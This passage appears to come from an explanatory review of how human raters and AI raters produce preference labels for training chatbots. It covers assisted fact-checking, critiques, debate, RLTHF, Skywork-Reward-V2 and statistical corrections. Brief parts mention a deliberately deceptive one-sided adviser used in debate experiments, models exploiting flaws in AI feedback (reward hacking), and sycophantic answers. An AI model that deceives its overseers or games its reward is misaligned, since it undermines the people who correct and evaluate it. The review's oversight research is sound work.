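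Raters who make an overall choice face the same trade-off, but each makes it privately and perhaps differently on each pair. With separate scores, the developer chooses the weights, can publish them, and can change them without collecting new labels. This is an improvement if the raters' job is to apply the developer's standards, but if their job is to represent the public, it takes the choice of weights away from them.

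Some researchers have tried telling raters how much weight to give each quality. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* describes a study in which workers earned one cent per comparison for choosing the answer that better matched the "preference vector" (0.7071, 0.7071) for helpfulness and verbosity.

The instructions in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) define verbosity as having a suitable length. The two numbers give equal weight, but the workers had no scores to multiply by them, so they probably relied on a general impression.

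In HelpSteer2, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the rater's choice between them. The other four scores added little, possibly because raters already take correctness and clarity into account when they score helpfulness. But a five-point scale is coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which is a good reason to also ask raters which answer they prefer.

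### What raters miss when nobody asks about it

A list of questions can also narrow what raters look for. Sparrow provides evidence on both sides. Raters testing the general rule against harm had all the specific rules in their instructions as examples, but they seldom tried to get the chatbot to give financial advice. Raters assigned only the rule against financial advice succeeded much more often. Mentioning a problem in the instructions was therefore much less effective than asking raters about it directly.

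On the other hand, at least 19 of 566 conversations that tested the general rule contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, so most forms would benefit from one open question. Asking only for an overall choice is not enough, because raters who make one also overlook problems. Glaese and colleagues suspect that many of Sparrow's preference raters, who had never worked with the rules, unknowingly chose answers that broke them.

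Leaving a quality out of the reward can make it worse. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues' reward model judged 73.5% of the language model's sentences free of factual errors. That share rose to 82.5% after training with all three rewards, but fell to 64% after training without the reward for factual accuracy. The language model had learned to answer directly without drawing on the source passages, and it made facts up.

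Some problems show up only across many answers. A chatbot can obey a rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always following the stereotype, Sparrow's training raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. Raters can't find this kind of bias with a form that covers only one pair of answers.

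A free-text field lets raters mention things the developer did not think to list. But raters may not know, or may not write down, everything that influenced them. A rater who preferred answer A for its confident tone would probably write that it was more informative, and believe it. Sharma and colleagues detected the preference for agreement by analysing which answers raters chose. A developer who relied on stated reasons could easily have missed it.

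Reasons have not proved useful as training data either. Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to write a reason before naming the better answer, and it was right on 88.1% of RewardBench pairs. The same kind of model trained to give only the verdict was right on 90.0%. Since every HelpSteer rater had to write a reason, we also can't tell from the data whether writing one makes people choose more carefully. To test that, researchers would have to use pairs with known errors and ask only some raters, chosen at random, to explain their choices.

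Reasons are more promising as a way to check labels. A second person can verify a reason like "A has the wrong prize" in a minute. A rater who writes "A is more informative" may not have checked the prize at all, so a developer could send that pair to someone who will.

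## Does help from an AI assistant make human raters more accurate?

A rater who prefers the wrong Marie Curie answer may not have had time to look up the prize. An AI assistant could help by searching the web and showing a quotation about the 1903 physics prize, leaving the rater to draw the conclusion. It could write a critique that points to "in chemistry" in answer A and explains the mistake. It could give a verdict with a confidence score, such as "A is inaccurate, 95% confident". Two assistants could also argue for opposite answers and let the rater decide.

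An AI assistant can make raters less accurate than they would be without it if they over-rely on it, following it even when it is wrong. Raters can also under-rely on it by ignoring good help. One cause of over-reliance is anchoring, in which people's judgment shifts towards the first answer they see.

Raters should do better with an AI assistant than without one, and they should add something the assistant could not supply alone. If a rater with an assistant is right 85% of the time and the assistant alone is right 88% of the time, a developer who cares only about accuracy could drop the rater.

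### The DeepMind fact-checking study

The most thorough test, from Google DeepMind, is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

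The researchers then trained an AI rater, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to do the same task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs with that verdict. If 20 of 33 outputs had the verdict "accurate", for example, its confidence was 61%.

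In the first round, 475 people recruited through Prolific checked the sentences without help from the AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6%, and the AI rater 87.7%. An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7%, a difference the paper does not explain, but the AI was more accurate on either figure. The scoring slightly favoured the AI, because it always gave a verdict, while a person's answer of "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong.

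People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority on those 280 and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. By our calculation from the published percentages, the AI was right on about 1,682 sentences overall and about 169 of the 280, which leaves about 1,513 correct verdicts among the rest.

| Who judges the 280 uncertain sentences | Right on those 280 | Right on all 1,918 |
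|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5%, about 169 | 1,682, or 87.7% |
| Majority of raters without help | 71.3%, about 200 | 1,713, or 89.3% |
| Majority of raters who saw evidence | 84.5%, about 237 | 1,750, or 91.2% |

The paper gives the last total as 91.3%, and rounding explains the difference. The evidence was a list of the AI's search results and the quotes it selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

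Even perfect raters could only have raised the total to 93.5%, because the AI was confident and wrong on about 125 sentences that no person checked. Those make up about three quarters of the errors left in the best result. If the AI's confident mistakes are mostly in one direction, a new model trained on these labels would learn that bias.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new data. But other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

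### Which formats caused over-reliance?

To compare kinds of help, the researchers divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine each saw a different selection of its output. The table shows how individual raters did on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
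| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Reasoning, confidence or both, but no verdict (two formats) | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
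| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters clearly over-relied on the AI's verdict when an explanation or a confidence score made it more persuasive, even though the interface warned them that the AI could be wrong. Quotes without a verdict were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%.

The quotes may still have been useful when the AI reached the wrong verdict, because the AI can find a good source and then misread it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict and did not check whether the quotes themselves were misleading.

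Raters who saw the quotes, reasoning and verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, their accuracy when it was wrong must have been about 45%:

0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × 45% ≈ 69.8%

Compared with working alone, raters gained about 15 points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. These changes nearly cancel out on sentences that are hard for the AI. On easier sentences, where the AI is right far more often, the same format could look like a clear success. A developer therefore needs to test an assistant on the cases that raters will receive.

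Majority voting can turn this small average gain into a loss. Suppose five raters judge each sentence independently and all sentences of a given type are equally hard. On sentences the AI gets wrong, the majority would be right 71% of the time without help but 41% of the time with the AI's quotes, reasoning and verdict. Across all 280 sentences, the majority's accuracy would fall from 80% to 75%. The actual figures would differ because real raters share some mistakes even when they work alone, but a developer who plans to use majority votes should also test how the assistant affects their accuracy.

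Paying raters for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among raters who worked without help, those offered the bonus were 67.1% accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it.

Every kind of help also made raters slower, so some of the benefit of quotes may come from raters spending longer on each sentence. Extra time cannot explain the whole benefit, because raters who saw only search results took the longest and did not clearly improve.

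### How much of the improvement came from practice?

The 91.3% result comes from a separate round open to people who had taken part before. The comparison figure of 89.3% comes from the first round. The increase therefore reflects practice as well as evidence, and perhaps other differences between the rounds.

The ten-group experiment gives a better estimate of the effect of evidence at that stage, because its groups worked over the same period and did not overlap. In that experiment, evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences by 6 points. Majority accuracy on the same sentences rose by 13 points between the first round and the later evidence round. The two gains are not directly comparable, because one is for individuals and the other is for majorities, but the 13-point gain should not be credited to evidence alone.

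Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Using the raters' majority on the uncertain sentences gave a combined accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918.

Showing practised raters the AI's full output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combined accuracy was 88.9%, still higher than the AI's alone but lower than when the AI was combined with unaided raters.

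Practice may therefore explain much of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. The gap between 91.3% and 90.3% is hard to interpret because the later round also had fewer ratings per sentence. Practised raters may have learned to find sources on their own that the assistant used to supply. Seeing the assistant's searches may also have taught some of them how to do this, in which case the help had a lasting benefit that would not show up in the later comparison.

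The study gives good evidence that people can correct some of an AI rater's mistakes, because it measured accuracy against reference labels rather than by agreement among the same raters. It gives weaker evidence that they need an AI assistant's help to do so. The study tested single factual sentences, not preferences between whole answers, and did not train a model on the resulting labels.

A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a similar imbalance with a newer AI and more varied questions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the two answers that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions where the AI had low confidence, this help raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, which is lower by less than one question.

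People improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet the stricter definition used here because people did no worse than they had alone. However, they tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. A developer who shows several suggestions should at least randomise their order.

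### Can critiques help people find mistakes?

Quotes are less useful for judging a program or a summary of a long text, where the rater has to find a flaw in the answer itself. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques for this purpose in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked raters to list everything wrong with short summaries of particular aspects of a passage. In some summaries, another person had deliberately hidden a flaw.

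Raters who could see a language model's critiques found the flaw hidden in a summary 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them. The raters did not simply accept every critique, since the people who had planted the flaws judged a similar share of the raters' criticisms valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

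Finding flaws is only part of choosing between two answers. Raters who saw critiques also gave the model's summaries lower scores, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Some of that drop may be deserved, but reading a list of faults could also make a good answer seem worse. If an assistant finds more to say about one answer than the other, that could bias the comparison. Saunders and colleagues first tried having people compare answers, but found that task harder to work with. Their main result is therefore evidence about spotting errors and does not establish that critiques improve preference labels.

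Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

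CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. In another test, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. On code with naturally occurring errors, these contractors wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

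The researchers also applied the critic to ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, they asked another person to look at the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged a supposedly flawless answer that poorly only 6% of the time.

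That comparison probably overstates the effect of critiques. The 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic claimed to find a problem, while the 6% figure comes from a separate check without critiques. In a fair comparison, two groups would review the same flagged answers, one with the critiques and one without. The critiques would also need to be carefully checked for accuracy, because the rate rises just as much when reviewers accept a convincing false claim as when they spot a real mistake.

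McAleese and colleagues assumed that a model would be better if raters caught more bugs when labeling its training data, but they did not train one to test this. They warn that critics can remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. If all raters see critiques from the same model, they can all pick up its mistakes. Giving different raters critiques from different models might reduce this risk, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

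### Do people judge better after hearing both sides?

A rater who sees only one critique may not know what a good reply would be. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person or weaker AI judges. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than making one convincing.

Early results on debate depended heavily on who had access to the relevant information. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about long stories. Debate worked better in later experiments, where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results.

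*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A person comparing chatbot answers can often search the same web as the debaters, so the favourable results with hidden texts may not apply to that task.

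The DeepMind fact-checking study included a simple form of debate, in which raters saw one full AI output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less than with no help, although the difference could be due to chance. Seeing both sides kept raters from relying too much on the AI, but they also gained nothing when one side had the correct explanation. They had to read about twice as much text as in the next longest format, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

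More recent experiments are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate that presented both sides, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a one-sided adviser. Debate also improved accuracy among people sceptical of the scientific consensus, from 62.0% to 69.0%.

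Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a one-sided adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

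In these percentages, the number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53 among the 92 people in the debate group and fell from 41 to 39 among the 80 people in the other. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement. Its final score is also less impressive than the increase suggests, because 92 people guessing at random would give at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. The result supports the claim that debate moved people toward the correct answers, but does not establish that it made them reliable judges.

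The researchers assigned the one-sided adviser to argue for the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, regardless of the evidence. This is a reasonable way to study a deceptive assistant. But an ordinary assistant that tries to answer correctly would be right more often, so a developer cannot learn from the experiment whether debate works better than showing raters a good assistant's verdict or its sources.

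People's confidence after reading a debate helped indicate whether they were right. In combined data from Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment and group discussion experiment, people were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only 28% of the sample. A developer could accept confident labels and send the rest for more careful checking, though the threshold would need testing on new cases.

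Recent debate research, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), also studies AI judges as a source of training rewards. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that training through debate can make models less likely to exploit flaws in AI feedback. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, however, debate often failed to improve AI judges and sometimes made them worse. Results with AI judges are therefore a poor guide to results with human judges, and vice versa.

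### Should raters answer before seeing the AI's answer?

One way to limit anchoring is to have raters commit to an answer before they see the assistant's quotes or critique, then decide whether to change it. Jain and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, as evidence that committing first can reduce over-reliance by forcing people to think before they see the advice.

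Developers can record a rater's answers before and after the rater sees an AI assistant's verdicts, then check both sets against reference labels to see how many mistakes the assistant corrected and how many it introduced. Suppose a rater gets 70 out of 100 factual questions right alone and 76 right after seeing the verdicts. The verdicts might have corrected six mistakes and introduced none, or corrected 20 and introduced 14. The final accuracy is the same, but the second assistant is much more dangerous if its errors all favour confident or agreeable answers.

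The answers raters give before seeing the AI's verdict are also useful for testing the AI. If raters see the verdict before producing the labels used to grade the AI, some will copy its mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is. On questions of taste, the first answers preserve differences of opinion that an assistant might reduce.

Some annotation projects already collect labels in this order. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) had annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo judge what short texts implied about a speaker, such as age or gender, before anyone considered the AI's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements. Carro and colleagues likewise collected an answer before each debate. But neither project compared this order with showing the AI's output first, so their results don't measure how much anchoring it prevented.

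Raters who answer before seeing the assistant's help take longer, and they may defend their original answer when they should change it, which would replace some over-reliance on the assistant with under-reliance. An experiment could randomly assign raters to answer before or after seeing the help, give both groups the same total time, and count both the mistakes they correct and the correct answers they abandon.

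A developer who finds that an assistant helps should still hide it on a small random sample of items. Comparing raters' accuracy with and without it on similar items would show when practice has made the assistant unnecessary or harmful, as happened in the DeepMind study.

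## Which judgments should go to people and which to an AI rater?

AI labels are cheap enough that a developer can have a model judge every pair of answers and pay people to judge only some of them. This saves money, and the combined labels can be more accurate than labels from people or the AI alone. They will be more accurate only if the developer can predict which pairs the AI rater gets wrong and people judge those pairs better than it does.

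Suppose an AI rater is right on 85% of 10,000 pairs, people would be right on 80%, and the developer can afford human labels for 1,000 pairs:

| Pairs that go to people | AI's accuracy on them | People's accuracy on them | Correct labels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 8,500 |
| 1,000 random pairs | 85% | 80% | 8,450 |
| 1,000 that are harder for the AI than for people | 55% | 75% | 8,700 |
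| 1,000 that are hard for both | 55% | 50% | 8,450 |

Even in the best case, 1,300 labels are still wrong, and 1,050 of those are on pairs that no person saw.

In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI's confidence was a good enough guide for choosing which sentences people should judge. Other projects look for labels that don't fit the rest.

### How RLTHF finds doubtful labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method they developed at Microsoft, whose name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works in a cycle:

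1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the rejected answer from the score of the chosen one.
3. A large positive difference means that the label fits what the reward model has learned. A difference near zero or below it makes the label doubtful.
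4. The developer automatically flips the labels with the most negative differences. People judge the pairs that come next in the ranking.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look safe, then returns to step 2.

The method sets the cut-off for flipping labels based on the shape of the ranking. For example, if the differences start to climb steeply at +3, it flips labels with differences below −3.

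A reward model can disagree with labels it learned from because it has to fit tens of thousands of them with one set of scores, so the general pattern outweighs an occasional mistake. But the method can miss a consistent mistake. If GPT-4o usually favours the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, and labels that are wrong for this reason seem the least likely to be wrong.

Xu and colleagues include one check for this. Before the cycle starts, people look at a few of the labels that seem safest, fewer than one in a thousand pairs. If they disagree with many of these labels, the developer rewrites the instructions, which the researchers never had to do. A sample this small could show that the AI had misunderstood the task, but it would probably miss a bias that affects one pair in ten.

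The researchers tested RLTHF on two public datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's early work. They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest.

RLTHF raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of TL;DR. Training a new reward model on the fully relabelled data raised these figures to 91.8% and 89.6%, which Xu and colleagues describe as matching full human labelling. RLTHF's gain was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR, as the gain from having people label the same number of random pairs.

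Besides choosing which pairs people should label, the method counts each human label four times and leaves many doubtful AI labels out of the next round. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without those two steps, it reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels, because the many uncorrected AI labels outweighed the few corrections.

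### Where did RLTHF's human answers come from?

When the method called for a human judgment in this experiment, the researchers looked up the pair's label in the dataset instead of asking a person. Beforehand, they had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, flipped every label that didn't match its prediction, and treated the resulting labels as the truth. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

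After that step, every "human" label matches a reward model's ranking of the pair. Xu and colleagues did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and RLTHF would tend to pick out the mislabelled pairs. But it also gave them an unusually clean answer key, without the slips and disagreements of real raters. If the original raters usually favoured length, the flipping could have reversed the labels of people who had correctly chosen a short answer.

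The 6 to 7% figure therefore shows how often the method used a consistent answer key. Live raters would get the doubtful pairs, where people tend to disagree most, as they did in OpenAI's summarisation project. RLTHF counts each human label four times, so each human mistake would also count four times.

The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared its answers with those of the same model before preference training:

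| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF beat even the full set of flipped labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving noisy pairs out of the reward model's training. Another possible explanation is that an AI judge favours answers shaped by another AI's labels, although the poor result for GPT-4o's labels alone counts against this. The test did not measure whether the answers were more accurate or less sycophantic.

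### Can a small checked set guide millions of AI labels?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) put people at the start of the process in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in more than 99% of these pairs.

In the first stage, people checked a small "gold" set of pairs under a strict protocol. Each pair came with AI-written notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer should do. People had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI run any code. They could consult other AI models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

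AI raters labelled a larger "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then retrieved unlabelled pairs similar to the gold pairs that the model predicted wrongly or with low confidence. If the model gave a gold label a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Above 50%, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 60% led to four new pairs and 90% led to one.

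Several AI models, given similar gold examples in their instructions, labelled the new pairs. The researchers combined the labels and repeated this process eight times.

The second stage used no new human labels. Two reward models, one trained on the gold set and one from the first stage, helped determine which of the remaining labels to keep. AI raters rejudged pairs where the first-stage model's prediction differed from the existing label. This left 26 million pairs for training.

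Fewer than 20 people did the human work over about nine months. The paper says they checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the rate it reports, 2,000 to 3,000 a week, suggests a total nearer 100,000.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, one of these benchmarks, the worse answer has the more appealing style. The new model chose correctly on 86.5% of these pairs and the earlier one on 54.0%. This test gives more useful evidence about distortion than agreement with raters does, because the appealing style favours the wrong answer.

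### What did people contribute?

Liu and colleagues tested parts of the process separately, though only in the first round. Filtering new pairs with AI raters alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold examples to the AI raters' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without them.

In a longer comparison of eight rounds, the reward model reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. When the researchers also flipped rejected labels and trained on those pairs, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5.

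Human checking helped much more when people had more information and better tools. In another test, the starting reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when people also had the AI-written notes, and 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search and AI tools. Each version used a different set of pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people may not be real.

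The researchers also compared several kinds of label with the gold labels:

| Who produced the label | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI raters alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI raters with human checking | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

This table shows that the combination reproduces the gold labels well, but it can't show which labels are more correct. The people who made the gold labels had consulted some of the models that later served as AI raters, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a person accepted a false claim from one of those models, and the model repeated it as a rater, agreement with the gold labels would rise.

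The process also favours questions with clear answers. People checked objective and uncontroversial pairs first, and the researchers discarded pairs an annotator couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a constrained protocol may miss minority preferences. A reward model trained this way may be good at spotting mistakes in code but poor at predicting what different people want from a poem.

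### Correcting an overall figure with a human sample

When a developer needs only an overall figure, such as how often people would prefer a new model to an old one, an AI rater can judge every pair of responses while people judge a small random sample. The developer can then use the difference between the AI's and people's judgments on that sample to correct the AI's overall figure.

Suppose the AI rater prefers model A's answer in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On a random 500 of those pairs, the AI prefers A 61% of the time and people prefer A 55% of the time. The corrected figure is

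62% + (55% − 61%) = 56%

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The human sample alone already gives 55%, so the benefit is mostly in precision, and it depends on how often people and the AI disagree on individual pairs. The standard error of the human sample alone is about 2.2 points. For the corrected figure it is roughly as follows:

| Pairs on which people and the AI disagree | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without the AI |
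|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 1,140 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 590 |
| 30% | 2.5 points | 400 |

With 10% disagreement, adding the AI labels more than doubles the value of the 500 human labels. With 30% disagreement, the simple correction gives a less precise result than using the human labels alone, though a developer can avoid this by giving the AI's part of the formula less weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. One comparison, between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 493 votes, and the researchers used a random 10% of them as the human sample. Those 49 or so votes alone would give a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points at 90% confidence, so a good AI judge could help a lot.

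The sample has to be random, or the developer has to know each pair's chance of selection. If people labelled only the doubtful pairs that RLTHF picks out, the AI would look worse than it is and the correction would be too large. A developer can still favour doubtful pairs by giving them a higher known chance of selection and then weighting the results. A pair with a one-in-twenty chance of selection, for example, would count as twenty pairs.

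*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to two kinds of human judgment. Suppose two AI models each guess how polite a message is. A person can score the message themselves, which is expensive, or say which guess is closer. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), uses some fully labelled examples to decide which messages should get a score, a comparison or neither. If a score costs five times as much as a comparison, the budget for 1,000 comparisons could instead buy 100 scores and 500 comparisons.

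People still need to give some full scores. If a message deserves a 2 and the AI models guess 5 and 6, a person will choose 5 as the closer guess, and no number of such comparisons will show that both guesses are too high. Dong and colleagues prove more generally that the estimate can settle on the wrong value if the share of full labels is negligible. Comparisons are worth adding only when they provide enough information for their price.

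PCAL did better than simpler ways of spending the budget in a test on a public set of politeness ratings. But the researchers calculated each comparison from the existing human scores instead of asking people to make it, so the comparisons added no errors of their own. The researchers were also estimating how hedging relates to politeness, not training a chatbot.

### Can choosing informative pairs backfire?

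Active learning methods choose the pairs whose labels should improve a model the most. Many use general rules from experimental design, such as picking pairs that reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that such rules don't suit preference data well, and report that their own methods need fewer labels.

When an AI supplies some of the labels, choosing pairs can also bring out biases that had been cancelling each other. Imagine an AI judge that chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than people do on coding questions and 10 points less often on cooking questions. On an even mix, its average error is zero. If an active method picks 80% coding questions, the average error becomes

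0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that this can happen even when the judge has passed a calibration test on the original mix. Their method tries to separate what people want from the judge's own habits while choosing the pairs. In the simplest case, with one quality that people value and one bias in the judge, the useful information from the judge's labels is

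A − C² / D

A measures the information the labels would give about the quality if the judge were unbiased, D measures the information they give about the bias, and C measures the overlap between the two. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9 across the chosen pairs, only 19% of the information about accuracy remains, compared with 91% at a correlation of 0.3. A set of pairs is therefore much more useful if the accurate answer is sometimes the shorter one than if it is nearly always the longer one.

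In tests with Chatbot Arena data and 17 AI judges, the method lowered average regret by 29.1% compared with a version that ignored this overlap when choosing pairs. Regret is an estimate of how much worse a trained model would be than one trained on people's actual preferences. The method also predicted unseen human votes better. But Du and colleagues show that it can do worse than the other version if the developer has a poor description of the judge's biases. The method also can't correct biases in the human votes themselves.

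A study outside preference labelling suggests that careful selection may not always be worth the effort. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Four active learning methods had no reliable advantage over choosing comments at random.

A classifier trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 also beat one trained on 3,800 human labels. The AI labels cost $28 and the human ones $316. GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions as the human annotators, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, then whether it portrayed them negatively. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.2 answered a single overall question instead.

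Hakimi and colleagues still relied on people to test the classifiers, scoring them against human majority votes on 1,200 comments. An expert rechecked 120 of those comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3%. Some of the other AI set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition, and adding more AI labels would only repeat that kind of mistake. The study suggests that a small budget for human labels may sometimes do more good in testing than in training, but this may not hold for preferences between two long answers, which are harder to judge than a yes-or-no question about one comment.

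### Whose preferences does the human budget represent?

An AI rater may predict some people's preferences better than others'. If a developer spends its budget for human ratings only where that raises average accuracy, people whose preferences the AI predicts poorly may still be badly represented.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make that choice explicit with a method called welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA). A small AI model predicts which of two answers each person would prefer, and three stronger models estimate where it is likely to be wrong. If the small model gives answer A a probability p and the stronger models give it an average of m, the expected squared error is

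m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

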